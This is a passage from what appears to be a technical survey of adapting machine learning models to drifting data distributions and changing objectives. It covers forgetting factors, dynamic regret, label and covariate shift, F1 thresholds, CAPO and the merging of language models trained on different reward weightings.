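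These margins are small, and they do not measure the benefit of adapting at all, because they compare adaptation methods with each other and not with the same network left unchanged. Computer-generated blur is also a poor substitute for a change of season or region. A more informative test for a forest monitor would be to run the adapted and unchanged models on a few hundred labelled trees from the new region. Greater model confidence would not be evidence of success, because under concept drift a model can become more confident in diagnoses that are now wrong.

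## Following a distribution that keeps changing

One-off corrections are designed for a distribution that changes once and then stays the same. In a forest, sap flow falls throughout the autumn and rust spreads from tree to tree, so a monitor corrected in September may be wrong again by November. The monitor has to keep adapting, often with only a few new readings at a time.

### When change is too fast to learn

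Zhou points out that learning is not always possible if the distribution can change arbitrarily at every moment in unknown ways. Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether low sap flow means rust or good health. Past labels don't help predict today's, so every learner is wrong half the time on average, even with years of records.

The usual approach is to assume that recent data resemble current data, and that older data resemble them less. Zhou considers this assumption reasonable for many real tasks. It suits gradual changes, such as the onset of autumn. It fails just after a sudden change, but holds again once the new conditions have lasted for a while. It is less suitable when conditions recur, because this November may resemble last November more than it resembles August.

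### How much of the past to use

A sliding window applies the assumption directly: the learner trains on the latest $n$ instances and ignores the rest. Suppose the monitor estimates the current mean of a signal that rises by 0.01 per reading, and each reading has independent noise with variance 1. Averaging $n$ readings reduces the noise variance to $1/n$. But those readings are about $n/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags by about $0.01n/2$. The expected squared error is roughly

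$$\frac{1}{n}+\left(\frac{0.01\,n}{2}\right)^2.$$

This is 0.10 for $n=10$, 0.055 for $n=27$ and 0.26 for $n=100$. The short window leaves too much noise, and the long one lags too far behind.

For a drift of $\delta$ per step and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best window length is $n=(2\sigma^2/\delta^2)^{1/3}$, or 27 in the example. If the drift becomes ten times faster, the best length falls to 6, and a learner that keeps its window of 27 has a squared error of about 1.9. If the drift stops, the longest possible window is best.

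Forgetting replaces the sharp edge of the window with weights that shrink with age. For a mean, the update is

$$m_t=(1-\mu)\,m_{t-1}+\mu\,x_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the forgetting factor. A reading that is $k$ steps old has a weight proportional to $(1-\mu)^k$. With $\mu=0.074$, the squared error in the example is again about 0.055, but the learner stores one number instead of 27. After a sudden change, the window contains only new data once 27 readings have arrived. At that point, the forgetting version still gives about an eighth of its weight to readings from before the change.

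### Detecting drift and combining models

A fixed window or forgetting factor suits only one speed of change, so some methods adjust the window as data arrives. ADWIN, a drift detector from 2007, compares the averages of the older and newer parts of its window and drops the older part when the difference is too large to be chance. *CapyMOA* (Gomes, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library for stream learning that includes ADWIN and ABCD, a newer detector that monitors many features together. The library scores detectors partly by the delay between a drift and the alarm.

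That delay depends heavily on the size of the change. Suppose a monitor is normally wrong on 5 percent of trees, and a detector raises the alarm when the error rate is three standard errors above normal. About 19 labelled trees are typically enough to detect a jump to 20 percent, but detecting a rise to 7 percent takes more than 1,000. Slow drift can therefore do harm for a long time before a detector reacts, whereas a forgetting factor works without an alarm.

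Ensembles avoid choosing one window by keeping several models, often trained on different periods. They give more weight to models that have predicted well recently, drop poor ones and add new ones. Dynamic weighted majority (DWM) is a well-known example. If each mistake halves a model's weight and the ensemble drops models that fall below 1 percent of their starting weight, seven mistakes are enough to remove a model. This is useful after a permanent change, but it could delete a model trained on winter data during the summer, just before it would be useful again.

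Running many models takes time, but how much depends heavily on the software. Gomes and colleagues tested a 30-member ensemble on 100,000 instances. It took 34 seconds with CapyMOA, which uses a fast Java backend, and 1,396 seconds with River, a library written purely in Python.

### One-pass learning with a forgetting factor

Zhao and Zhou (2017), in *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning*, applied forgetting to a full linear model. Their method, DFOP, chooses the weights

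$$\hat w_t=\arg\min_w\sum_{i=1}^{t}(1-\mu)^{t-i}\,(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle)^2.$$

"Distribution-free" means that the method has no model of how the distribution changes. Solving this problem from scratch would require all the earlier instances. DFOP instead stores the current weights and a matrix $P_t$, which summarises the discounted inputs. With $\lambda=1-\mu$, each new example changes them as follows:

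$$P_t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_{t-1}-\frac{P_{t-1}x_tx_t^\top P_{t-1}}{\lambda+x_t^\top P_{t-1}x_t}\right),\qquad \hat w_t=\hat w_{t-1}+P_tx_t\,\big(y_t-\langle\hat w_{t-1},x_t\rangle\big).$$

The last bracket is the prediction error, and $P_tx_t$ determines how far each weight moves in response. If the only feature is the constant 1, $P_t$ settles at $\mu$ and the update becomes the running mean above. After each update, the learner can discard the example. With 30 sensors, $P_t$ has 900 entries no matter how long the stream is. For two classes, DFOP codes the labels as $-1$ and $+1$ and predicts the sign of the output.

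These formulas are a standard tool from signal processing. Zhao and Zhou believe they were the first to use them for changing streams under the one-pass restriction, and they added an error analysis. It assumes that the true weights take a random step in each round, that the steps average zero, and that large ones are rare. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\|w_t-\hat w_t\|\le A(1-\mu)^t+B\sqrt{\mu}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

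The first term comes from the wrong starting weights and soon vanishes. The second comes from noise in the labels, and the third from the drift. These two remain, so the guaranteed error falls to a floor above zero. If $B=1$ and $C=0.01$, for example, the best forgetting factor is 0.01, which gives a floor of 0.2. A factor of 0.1 or 0.001 gives a floor of about 0.35.

The analysis covers regression only, and it excludes a steady drift in one direction, such as the rising mean above, because its steps do not average to zero. The constants also depend on the largest size $P_t$ has reached. While a sensor reads zero, each update divides its entry in $P_t$ by $\lambda$. With $\mu=0.01$, the entry grows about 23,000-fold over 1,000 updates, and the next non-zero reading can then determine the sensor's weight almost alone.

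Zhao and Zhou compared DFOP with six other methods on 20 datasets. In their table, DFOP has the highest average accuracy on 14 of them, including one tie, although they count 15. On *hyperplane*, an artificial dataset with sudden changes, DFOP reached 90.1 percent, against 69.7 for the same method without forgetting and 88.4 for DWM. On spam, weather and Luxembourg, three of the real datasets, forgetting improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. On electricity data, DFOP scored 76.9 percent, below the 85.3 percent of a nearest-neighbour classifier with a sliding window.

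These results could be inflated because the algorithm, as printed, updates on each label before predicting it, which no system in use could do. The effect should be small with few features and a small $\mu$, but larger otherwise. On *hyperplane* and another artificial dataset, Zhao and Zhou also measured accuracy on separate test data, and DFOP was still slightly more accurate than DWM.

The suggested way to choose $\mu$ is to estimate how long conditions stay stable and take the reciprocal. On 12 artificial datasets with known intervals between changes, the values that worked well were 1 to 18 times this reciprocal. For *hyperplane*, with 9,000 instances between changes, a suitable $\mu$ was 0.002, which corresponds to a memory of about 500 instances. A memory as long as the stable period would retain too much old data after each change. But forgetting too fast is worse. With $\mu=0.5$,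 DFOP did much worse than the version without forgetting.

### Comparing a learner with a moving target

DFOP's analysis depends on a particular kind of drift. Online learning theory makes no assumption about how the data arise, and instead compares the learner's total loss with that of some reference. In each round $t$, the learner chooses a point $x_t$, such as the weights of a model, and then a loss function $f_t$ arrives. Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed point in hindsight:

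$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x).$$

Static regret is a weak standard when conditions change. Suppose the right value is 0 for 500 rounds and 1 for the next 500, and the loss is the distance from the right value. A learner that always answers 0.5 loses 500 in total, and so does the best fixed answer. The learner therefore has zero static regret even though it is wrong in every round.

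Dynamic regret allows the reference to move. For any sequence of comparison points $u_1,\dots,u_T$, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(u_t),\qquad P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|.$$

$P_T$ is the path length, the sum of the distances between consecutive comparison points. In the example, the sequence that switches from 0 to 1 has a path length of 1 and no loss, so the learner's dynamic regret against it is 500.

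Some studies compare the learner only with the best point for each round. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, object that this standard rewards overfitting. Even if the distribution never changes, noise makes the best point differ from one tree to the next. A guarantee for every possible sequence of comparison points avoids this problem because it also covers sequences that stay at one point.

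### Running several step sizes at once

In online gradient descent, which FESL also uses, a larger step size $\eta$ follows change faster but reacts more to noise. If $D$ is the largest distance between two permitted points and $G$ the largest possible gradient, the dynamic regret is at most

$$\frac{7D^2/4+DP_T}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,TG^2}{2}.$$

For $D=G=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is 0.019 when the comparison point never moves and 0.143 when the path length is 100. In the second case, the bound is about 1,430 with a step size of 0.143 and 5,530 with 0.019. However, nobody knows the path length in advance.

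Ader, which Zhang, Lu and Zhou introduced, therefore runs several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the previous one. Whatever the path length, some copy's step size is within a factor of two of the best. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough. Ader outputs a weighted average of the copies' points and reduces the weights of copies with high losses, using the same exponential rule as FESL.

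The basic version needs a gradient for every copy in every round. An improved one replaces the loss with the linear function

$$\ell_t(x)=\langle\nabla f_t(x_t),\,x-x_t\rangle.$$

A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so all the copies can use one gradient. For convex losses, the learner's regret under the real losses is at most its regret under the linear ones, so the guarantee still holds.

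The proof adds two costs. The best copy has a regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, because its step size is nearly right. Finding out which copy is best adds a term of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly with the path length. The total is therefore of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. With the published constants, and losses that vary by at most 1, the basic version's bound for 10,000 rounds is:

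| Path length | Bound on total regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2,273 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 6,876 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 21,397 | 2.14 |

No learner's regret can exceed 10,000 here, so the bound in the last row guarantees nothing. The bound reaches that limit at a path length of about 2,100. More generally, if $P_T=cT$ for some constant $c$, then $\sqrt{T(1+cT)}$ is close to $\sqrt{c}\,T$, so the bound grows as fast as the number of rounds, and the average regret need not fall however long the learner runs.

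A better algorithm could not remove this problem. Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved a lower bound of the same order by dividing the rounds into blocks and giving the learner a new, unrelated problem in each. A longer path allows more, shorter blocks. When the path length equals $DT$, each block lasts one round, and the worst-case regret is at least $GD/2$ per round because, as in the coin toss, the learner can never use what it has just learned. Outside the worst case, a long but predictable path can still be easy to follow. An extension of Ader handles such paths by taking a model of the expected movement and counting only departures from it toward the path length.

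Later work has improved the guarantee in two ways. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) describes bounds of order $\sqrt{(F_T+P_T)(1+P_T)}$, where $F_T$ is the total loss of the comparison points. If every round has a comparison point with low loss, this can be much smaller than Ader's bound. For $T=10{,}000$, $P_T=10$ and $F_T=100$, it is about 35, compared with about 332 for Ader, ignoring constants. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) uses Ader as a component to bound the regret over every interval, not just the whole stream. This is useful for a forest service because a low average loss over a year can hide a very high loss in October.

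### Following class frequencies without new labels

Ader needs the loss in every round, and so normally a label. Under label shift, unlabelled data can take its place. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* introduces ATLAS, which begins with a labelled dataset and a trained classifier and then receives a few unlabelled instances per round. It estimates the current class frequencies with black box shift estimation, as in the one-off correction, and uses them to reweight the average training loss of each class:

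$$\hat R_t(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\pi_{t,k}\,\hat R_0^k(w).$$

Here $\hat\pi_{t,k}$ is the estimated share of class $k$, and $\hat R_0^k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on training examples of that class.

Estimates from single rounds are noisy. With ten patients per round, the medical test from the previous section would estimate the share of sick patients with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and some estimates would be negative. ATLAS keeps the negative values because setting them to zero would bias the average upwards. The estimated loss may then not be convex in some rounds, but its expected value still is, which is enough for the proof. Like Ader, ATLAS runs gradient descent with several step sizes and combines the results.

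Let $V_T$ be the sum of the changes in the class frequencies from one round to the next. The expected dynamic regret is at most of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$ per round, unless the frequencies hardly change. If the drift is eight times slower, the bound is halved. The learner does not need to know $V_T$, but the requirements of black box shift estimation still apply.

A variant called ATLAS-ADA adds a guess about the next class frequencies, based, for example, on earlier periods with a similar mix. The table gives average error in percent on CIFAR-10 over 10,000 rounds, with ten unlabelled images per round. The class frequencies moved gradually from one mix to another in the slow shift and switched at random in the fast one.

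| Method | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier left unchanged | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Gradient descent, one small step size | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| ATLAS | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| ATLAS-ADA | 15.6 | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from adapting at all. Using several step sizes reduces the error by about another point when the shift is fast, and increases it slightly when the shift is slow. These streams satisfied the label shift assumption because the experimenters changed only the class frequencies. ATLAS and ATLAS-ADA also had lower errors than the other methods on a more realistic task, which was to recognise six ways of moving using data from phone sensors.

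*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses online regression to estimate the changing class frequencies. The method has optimal dynamic regret without knowing the amount of drift in advance, and it often improves accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Because it estimates the frequencies separately from training the classifier, it works with many kinds of model.

### Following changing inputs without new labels

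Covariate shift is harder to track because the learner needs a weight for every possible input instead of one per class. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose Accous in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*. In each round, the method re-estimates the density ratio used for importance weighting, then retrains the predictor on the original labelled data, which the service therefore has to keep.

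Estimating the ratio involves the same trade-off as estimating the drifting mean. The estimate is noisy if it uses only the few inputs from one round, but may be outdated if it uses all past inputs. Accous runs estimators on intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starts a new estimator whenever an interval ends. About ten are active after 1,000 rounds. The algorithm gives more weight to estimators that have done well. In a test where the distribution switched periodically, the estimator whose interval matched the switching period received the largest weight.

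The average extra risk, compared with the best model for each round, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}+\max\left\{\left(\frac{V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3},\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right\},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $N_0$ is the number of original labelled examples, and $V_T$ now adds up the changes in the input distribution. The power of one third also appears in the drifting mean, where the best window has a squared error proportional to $\delta^{2/3}$ and so a typical error proportional to $\delta^{1/3}$. The guarantee requires covariate shift, density ratios below some limit, and ratios that fit the method's logistic model exactly. The last condition is unlikely to hold for real sensor data.

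Zhang and colleagues created streams by mixing two datasets, or two parts of one dataset, in changing proportions, with five unlabelled instances per round. The table gives some of the average errors, in percent.

| Data and shift | Unchanged model | Ratio from all past inputs | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, slow | 10.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Breast, fast | 11.7 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| MNIST and SVHN digits, slow | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
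| MNIST and SVHN digits, fast | 11.3 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, slow | 29.2 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, fast | 33.2 | 31.2 | 30.7 |

Using all past inputs worked best in the first row, where old data stayed useful. On the digits with a fast shift, it was worse than not adapting. Accous never did worse than the unchanged model in this table, but on the image data its gains were only 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

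A more natural test used American high-school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013. The labelled data ended in 1945, and later photographs arrived in order, ten per round. Using all past inputs worked well at first but led to large errors after about 400 rounds, because fashion and the population had changed so much that the early photographs in the stream were a poor guide to the later ones. Accous had the lowest average error.

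### Adapting a network to its own predictions

Test-time adaptation also uses unlabelled data, but usually without estimating what has changed. It often makes the network more confident by reducing the entropy $H$ of its class probabilities. With two classes and natural logarithms, $H$ falls from 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01, whether or not the favoured class is right. A network that gives every tree the same label with complete certainty has zero entropy, so reducing entropy over a long stream can lead to this useless solution.

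A small calculation shows how this can happen even when the distribution stays the same. Let $z$ be a tree's score in favour of "healthy", which gives that label a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p),$$

so reducing the entropy pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Suppose 60 percent of the trees are healthy with a score of 1, the rest are diseased with a score of −1, and adaptation can change only a constant $b$ added to every score. At the start, all the predictions are right. But the healthy majority pulls harder, so $b$ rises, which weakens the pull of the diseased trees further. With a step size of 0.01, $b$ reaches 1 after about 1,300 updates. Until then, accuracy stays at 100 percent. Afterwards, the network labels every tree as healthy, and accuracy falls to 60 percent.

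A test with 1,000 updates would miss this failure. Real networks have many more adjustable weights, and their designers can add safeguards, such as skipping uncertain predictions, so the timing will differ. The example still shows why good results on short streams are weak evidence about long ones.

ATLAS also learns from predicted labels, but it avoids this feedback because the predictions come from the original classifier. That classifier never changes, and its error rates are known from labelled data. Test-time adaptation has no fixed reference like this unless the designers add one. One simple option is to reset the network to its original weights at regular intervals. Resetting every 1,000 updates would prevent the collapse in the example, but would also erase whatever the network had learned about a lasting change.

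## Changing the objective of a trained model

When the operators of a forest monitoring system start to prioritize saving power over accuracy, the objective changes but the data stay the same. How much of the trained model they can keep depends on how the new objective relates to the old one. Sometimes they only need to move a threshold, sometimes they need to correct the model, and sometimes they have to train several models in advance.

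### The best threshold depends on the measure

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of being sick, and 100 of them really are. The clinic can flag only patients with a high probability, or it can lower the threshold:

| Threshold | Sick patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 94.0% | 0.625 |
| Low | 80 | 50 | 93.0% | 0.696 |

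The high threshold gives better accuracy and the low one a better F1. The reason lies in the 70 patients between the two thresholds, of whom 30, or 43 percent, are sick. Flagging a group of patients improves accuracy only if more than half of them are sick. F1 follows a different rule, because it equals

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{sick patients found}}{\text{all sick patients}+\text{all flagged patients}}.$$

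Flagging $n$ more patients, a share $p$ of whom are sick, adds $2pn$ to the numerator of F1 and $n$ to its denominator. F1 therefore rises whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.625, the threshold for $p$ is about 31 percent, so flagging the 70 patients raises F1.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) uses the same reasoning to derive a general rule that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. Oddly, if a classifier cannot tell patients apart and gives each one a probability of 10 percent, the best policy for F1 is to flag all of them, which gives an F1 of 0.18, while flagging nobody gives zero.

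If the clinic can put a price on each kind of error, the threshold is simpler. Flagging a patient is worthwhile when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

If missing a case of a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a classifier should flag patients whose predicted probability of disease is above 10 percent. This threshold stays the same when the disease becomes more common, provided the probabilities remain calibrated. The threshold that maximizes F1 changes, because it equals half the best achievable F1, which depends on how common the disease is.

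### When moving the threshold is enough

If a trained model ranks cases by their true probability of being positive, it needs only a new threshold to maximize F1 or its variants, as *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proved. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) extended the result to a wide family of measures that increase with the numbers of true positives and true negatives.

Some measures require random decisions when many cases have the same probability. Suppose all patients look identical, and the measure is the share of sick patients found times the share of healthy patients cleared. Flagging everyone or no one gives zero, but tossing a coin for each patient gives 0.25 on average. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) proved that a threshold, sometimes combined with random decisions, is optimal for any measure computed from the counts of right and wrong answers.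 With several classes, a weight for each kind of error replaces the threshold. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) showed that, under mild assumptions, the best classifier for a complicated measure is also the best for some set of these weights.

These theorems assume the true probabilities are known, but a real model may rank cases badly. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) gives an example with 100,000 artificial cases, where the best possible F1 is 67.5 percent. Two kinds of support vector machine reached that score after their thresholds were tuned, but logistic regression reached at most 56.5 percent. Logistic regression ranks cases along one straight direction, but the true probabilities in these data follow curves, so no threshold could separate the right cases.

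Two other changes of objective, to AUROC and to power use, always require a different model. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which a new threshold doesn't change. Power use depends on which sensors run and how much the model computes, and the threshold affects neither.

### Correcting existing classifiers with CAPO

Training a model directly for F1 is difficult because F1 is not a sum over cases, so the effect of one more false alarm depends on all the other predictions. Li, Tsang and Zhou (2010), in *Efficient Optimization of Performance Measures by Classifier Adaptation*, avoid most of this difficulty with a method called CAPO. It takes ordinary classifiers, which may have been trained for accuracy, and learns a correction for the new measure.

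Let $f^1,\dots,f^m$ be the existing classifiers, each of which answers $+1$ or $-1$. The adapted classifier outputs the sign of

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_jf^j(x)+\langle w,x\rangle.$$

The first part is a weighted vote, and the second is a linear correction. With a single classifier of weight 1, the correction reverses the classifier's decision only where it has the opposite sign and a magnitude greater than 1.

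To fit $a$ and $w$, CAPO treats the labels of all $n$ training cases as a single answer. A complete labelling $y'$ gets the score $S(y')=\sum_i y'_i\,g(x_i)$, and the true labelling $y$ should beat every other by a margin that depends on the new measure:

$$\min_{a,w,\xi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac B2\|a\|^2+C\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(y)-S(y')\ge\Delta(y,y')-\xi\ \text{ for all }y'\ne y.$$

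Here $\Delta(y,y')$ is the loss under the new measure, such as $1-F_1$. The low threshold in the clinic gives a labelling with a loss of 0.304, so the true labelling must score at least 0.304 higher. The largest shortfall is $\xi$, and $C$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Keeping $w$ small keeps the new classifier close to the old ones.

For 1,000 patients there are $2^{1000}$ labellings, each with its own condition, far too many to list. The algorithm starts with no conditions, finds the labelling whose condition the current solution violates most, adds that condition and solves the problem again. It repeats this until no violation exceeds a set tolerance. The search is manageable because F1 depends only on the number of sick patients found and the number of false alarms. With 100 sick patients, these counts have $101\times901=91{,}001$ combinations, and sorting the patients by score gives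 the labelling with the largest violation for each.

CAPO's procedure comes from SVM-perf, Thorsten Joachims's method for training linear classifiers for such measures from scratch. SVM-perf can also learn curved boundaries, but each round then compares all pairs of training cases several times. On IJCNN1, a dataset from a neural network competition with 49,990 training cases, one pass takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. CAPO instead gets its curved boundaries from the existing classifiers. It adds their outputs to the features and runs the fast linear method, which often needs fewer rounds because the outputs are already a good starting point.

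### What the correction adds

Li and colleagues tested CAPO on five datasets and four measures: accuracy, F1, AUROC, and the value at which precision equals recall. The nonlinear version of SVM-perf did not finish within 24 hours on any of the 15 tasks that used a measure other than accuracy. The table gives the test F1 of two kinds of existing classifier before and after the correction. The kernel classifier is a fast method related to the support vector machine.

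| Dataset | Kernel classifier | With CAPO | Neural network | With CAPO | Linear SVM-perf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN1 | 0.754 | 0.762 | 0.264 | 0.575 | 0.557 |
| Faces | 0.467 | 0.466 | 0.177 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Reuters news | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.144 | 0.746 | 0.738 |
| DNA | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.845 |
| Digits | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.749 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

The correction hardly changed the F1 of the kernel classifiers. It greatly improved some of the neural networks, but they then did only slightly better than a linear classifier trained from scratch. On the Reuters data, the corrected models' performance seems to have come almost entirely from the correction.

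The comparison also leaves out the easiest remedy, a new threshold for the existing classifier. In the other results for Reuters, the network's precision and recall were both 0.374 at their break-even point, so F1 was also 0.374 there. A new threshold could therefore have raised F1 from 0.144 to 0.374, closing about 39 percent of the gap to linear SVM-perf's 0.738.

CAPO helped more with AUROC. On Reuters, the kernel classifier's AUROC rose from 93.6 to 98.7, although linear SVM-perf reached 98.8. In a separate test with five kernel classifiers, a weighted vote without the correction scored 79.8 on Reuters and CAPO scored 98.5. A weighted vote of five yes-or-no answers can take at most 32 values, so many cases tie, and the correction can rank them.

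The time saved varies as much. Using three existing classifiers, CAPO took 58 seconds to choose settings for F1 on the DNA data, while linear SVM-perf took 10,202. On IJCNN1, CAPO took 6,653 seconds and SVM-perf 12,281. On Reuters, CAPO took 68 seconds and SVM-perf 60, and training the three classifiers had taken almost an hour more. That training adds no time if the classifiers are already in use, as they usually are when an objective changes.

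Operators do not have to foresee the new measure when they train the original classifiers. Li and colleagues trained 50 kernel classifiers and kept the five that did best on the target measure. This raised the average quality of the inputs, but CAPO's results stayed about the same or fell slightly. But CAPO needs labelled training data when the measure changes, so a one-pass learner that has discarded its data would have to collect new labels first.

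### Preparing for several known objectives

Sometimes designers know which objectives will matter but not how much each will count. A clinic might want a portable heart monitor that makes few errors and uses little power, and leave the balance for later. Suppose it can choose from four models:

| Model | Error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 mW |
| B | 6% | 7 mW |
| C | 10% | 2 mW |
| D | 7% | 8 mW |

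One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D, so nobody has a reason to choose D. No model dominates A, B or C, so they are Pareto optimal and together form the Pareto front. A clinic that keeps all three can switch models when its priorities change, without further training.

Practitioners often use evolutionary algorithms to find a front among millions of possible models. These algorithms start with a varied set of models and create new ones by making small random changes, such as dropping a sensor from B, or by combining the settings of existing models, such as A and C. They measure every new model on all the objectives, delete dominated models and repeat. If dropping a sensor leaves B's error rate at 6 percent and cuts its power use to 6 milliwatts, the new model replaces B.

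Zhou notes that critics dismiss these algorithms as pure heuristics, and points to recent theoretical guarantees on how close some of them come to the best solutions. The search still takes a lot of computation, because every candidate must be tested and often trained. It also becomes less selective as objectives are added. If ten objectives ranked models independently, one of two random models would dominate the other in only one of 512 comparisons, so the algorithm could discard almost no models.

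A common shortcut is to minimise a weighted sum, $u\times\text{error}+(1-u)\times\text{power}$, and vary the weight $u$, but this can miss parts of the front. With equal weights, A and C both score 6 and B scores 6.5. A beats B whenever $u$ is above 0.43, and C beats B whenever $u$ is below 0.56, so B never has the lowest score. But if the clinic allows at most 8 percent errors and 8 milliwatts, B is the best choice and A and C are unacceptable.

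Other formulas can find B. One minimises the error rate among models below a power limit. Another minimises the larger of the two weighted terms, which with equal weights is 3.5 for B and 5 for A and C. Missing B matters less if only averages count, because using A on half the days and C on the other half averages 6 percent errors and 6 milliwatts, which is better than B, but a device with a fixed power limit cannot alternate this way.

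### Learning an objective from comparisons

Users cannot always state what they want, but they may be able to say which of two models they like better. Metric elicitation uses such answers to reconstruct the user's measure. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, take a doctor who has never put numbers on the harm of a missed cancer or a false alarm. They assume that the doctor's hidden measure is

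$$\phi=m_1\times\text{true positives}+m_0\times\text{true negatives}.$$

The best threshold for this measure is $m_0/(m_1+m_0)$, so finding the threshold the doctor likes best reveals the ratio of the two values. The doctor's satisfaction rises up to that threshold and falls after it, so a binary search can compare classifiers with different thresholds and discard half of the remaining range in each round. Seven rounds of four comparisons are enough for the precision in the experiments. The number of questions grows logarithmically with the required precision, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this growth.

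In a simulation with hidden values of 0.98 and 0.17, the search returned 0.99 and 0.17. Real doctors would make mistakes, mostly when two classifiers have nearly equal value. The resulting error grows with the square root of the smallest difference that the doctor can reliably detect. Satisfaction hardly changes near the best threshold, so even a small uncertainty about satisfaction leaves a wide range of possible thresholds.

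Ratio measures, such as F1, need a second search among deliberately bad classifiers, and the results are less reliable. On simulated telescope data, the search estimated the weights in the numerator as 0.23 and 0.77, when the true values were 0.8 and 0.2. The recovered measure was still nearly proportional to the true one on the classifiers tested, so it could be used to choose among them, but it may be misleading if the class frequencies change later. The method also can't handle objectives that don't depend on counts of right and wrong answers, such as power use or ease of interpretation.

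Ding and Zhou (2018), in *Preference Based Adaptation for Learning Objectives*, search for a training objective instead. They assume that a good one is a weighted sum of known losses,

$$L_w=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\ell_k,$$

possibly with a penalty for complexity, and learn the weights from comparisons. In each round, their algorithm DL²M trains a model for the current weights, and the user compares it with the previous round's model. The algorithm updates its estimate of the best weights, adds a random disturbance that is larger in directions it knows little about, and uses the result for the next model. Comparing each model with the last one means that only one new model is needed per round.

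A companion method, Adapt-Boost, reduces the computation needed to build each of these models. It starts with one model per loss. It then builds the model for a new set of weights in small steps, each adding a small amount of an existing model and a simple correction. Losses with higher weights have more influence on the choice of step.

Ding and Zhou tested both methods on six datasets in which an item can have several labels, using four measures for each. They combined two losses. For 20 rounds, a program simulated the user by picking whichever model scored better on validation data. The table gives the average rank among six methods, where 1 is best.

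| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| First loss only | 5.71 |
| Second loss only | 4.21 |
| Equal weights | 3.67 |
| Equal weights, Adapt-Boost | 2.83 |
| Learned weights | 2.42 |
| Learned weights, Adapt-Boost | 1.58 |

Some gains were substantial. On a dataset of emotions, the share of label pairs in the wrong order fell from 29.9 percent with equal weights to 25.4 percent with both methods. On CAL500, it fell only from 18.2 to 18.1 percent. However, the baselines used fixed weights, while the learned weights were adjusted over 20 attempts guided by the true measure. The comparison does not include trying 20 different weights and keeping the best, which might have done as well.

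The task becomes much harder with more losses. In simulations with 100 losses, the plotted results extend to 50,000 comparisons, far more than a person would make. The simulated user was also unusually consistent. When two models differed in value by 0.05, it picked the better one 99 percent of the time, whereas the probability model in the theory implies 51 percent. Comparisons are therefore a practical way to balance a few known losses, but they cannot uncover an aim that none of those losses reflects.

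### Language models with an adjustable balance

In 2022, Zhou wrote that changing objectives were rarely studied, but language models have since made one version of the problem a popular research topic. Developers usually train these models to raise a score from a reward model, which predicts what people will like. One reward model may score helpfulness, another harmlessness and a third humour, and users differ in how much they want of each. Training a separate model for every weighting of these scores works, but quickly becomes too expensive.

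One alternative is to merge parameters. The developer trains one model per objective and averages their parameters according to the user's weights:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\theta^{(m)}.$$

If a parameter is 1.0 in the helpful model and 2.0 in the humorous one, averaging them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 1.2. The models must have the same architecture and start training from the same parameters, and training does not ensure that the averaged model behaves as intended.

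*Bone Soups* (2025) trains the original models on mixtures of rewards and adjusts the merging shares to account for those mixtures. Suppose one model was trained with 70 percent of the weight on helpfulness and the other with 30 percent. A user who wants a weight of 60 percent merges them in shares of 0.75 and 0.25, because $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.3=0.6$. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines merging with guidance during text generation.

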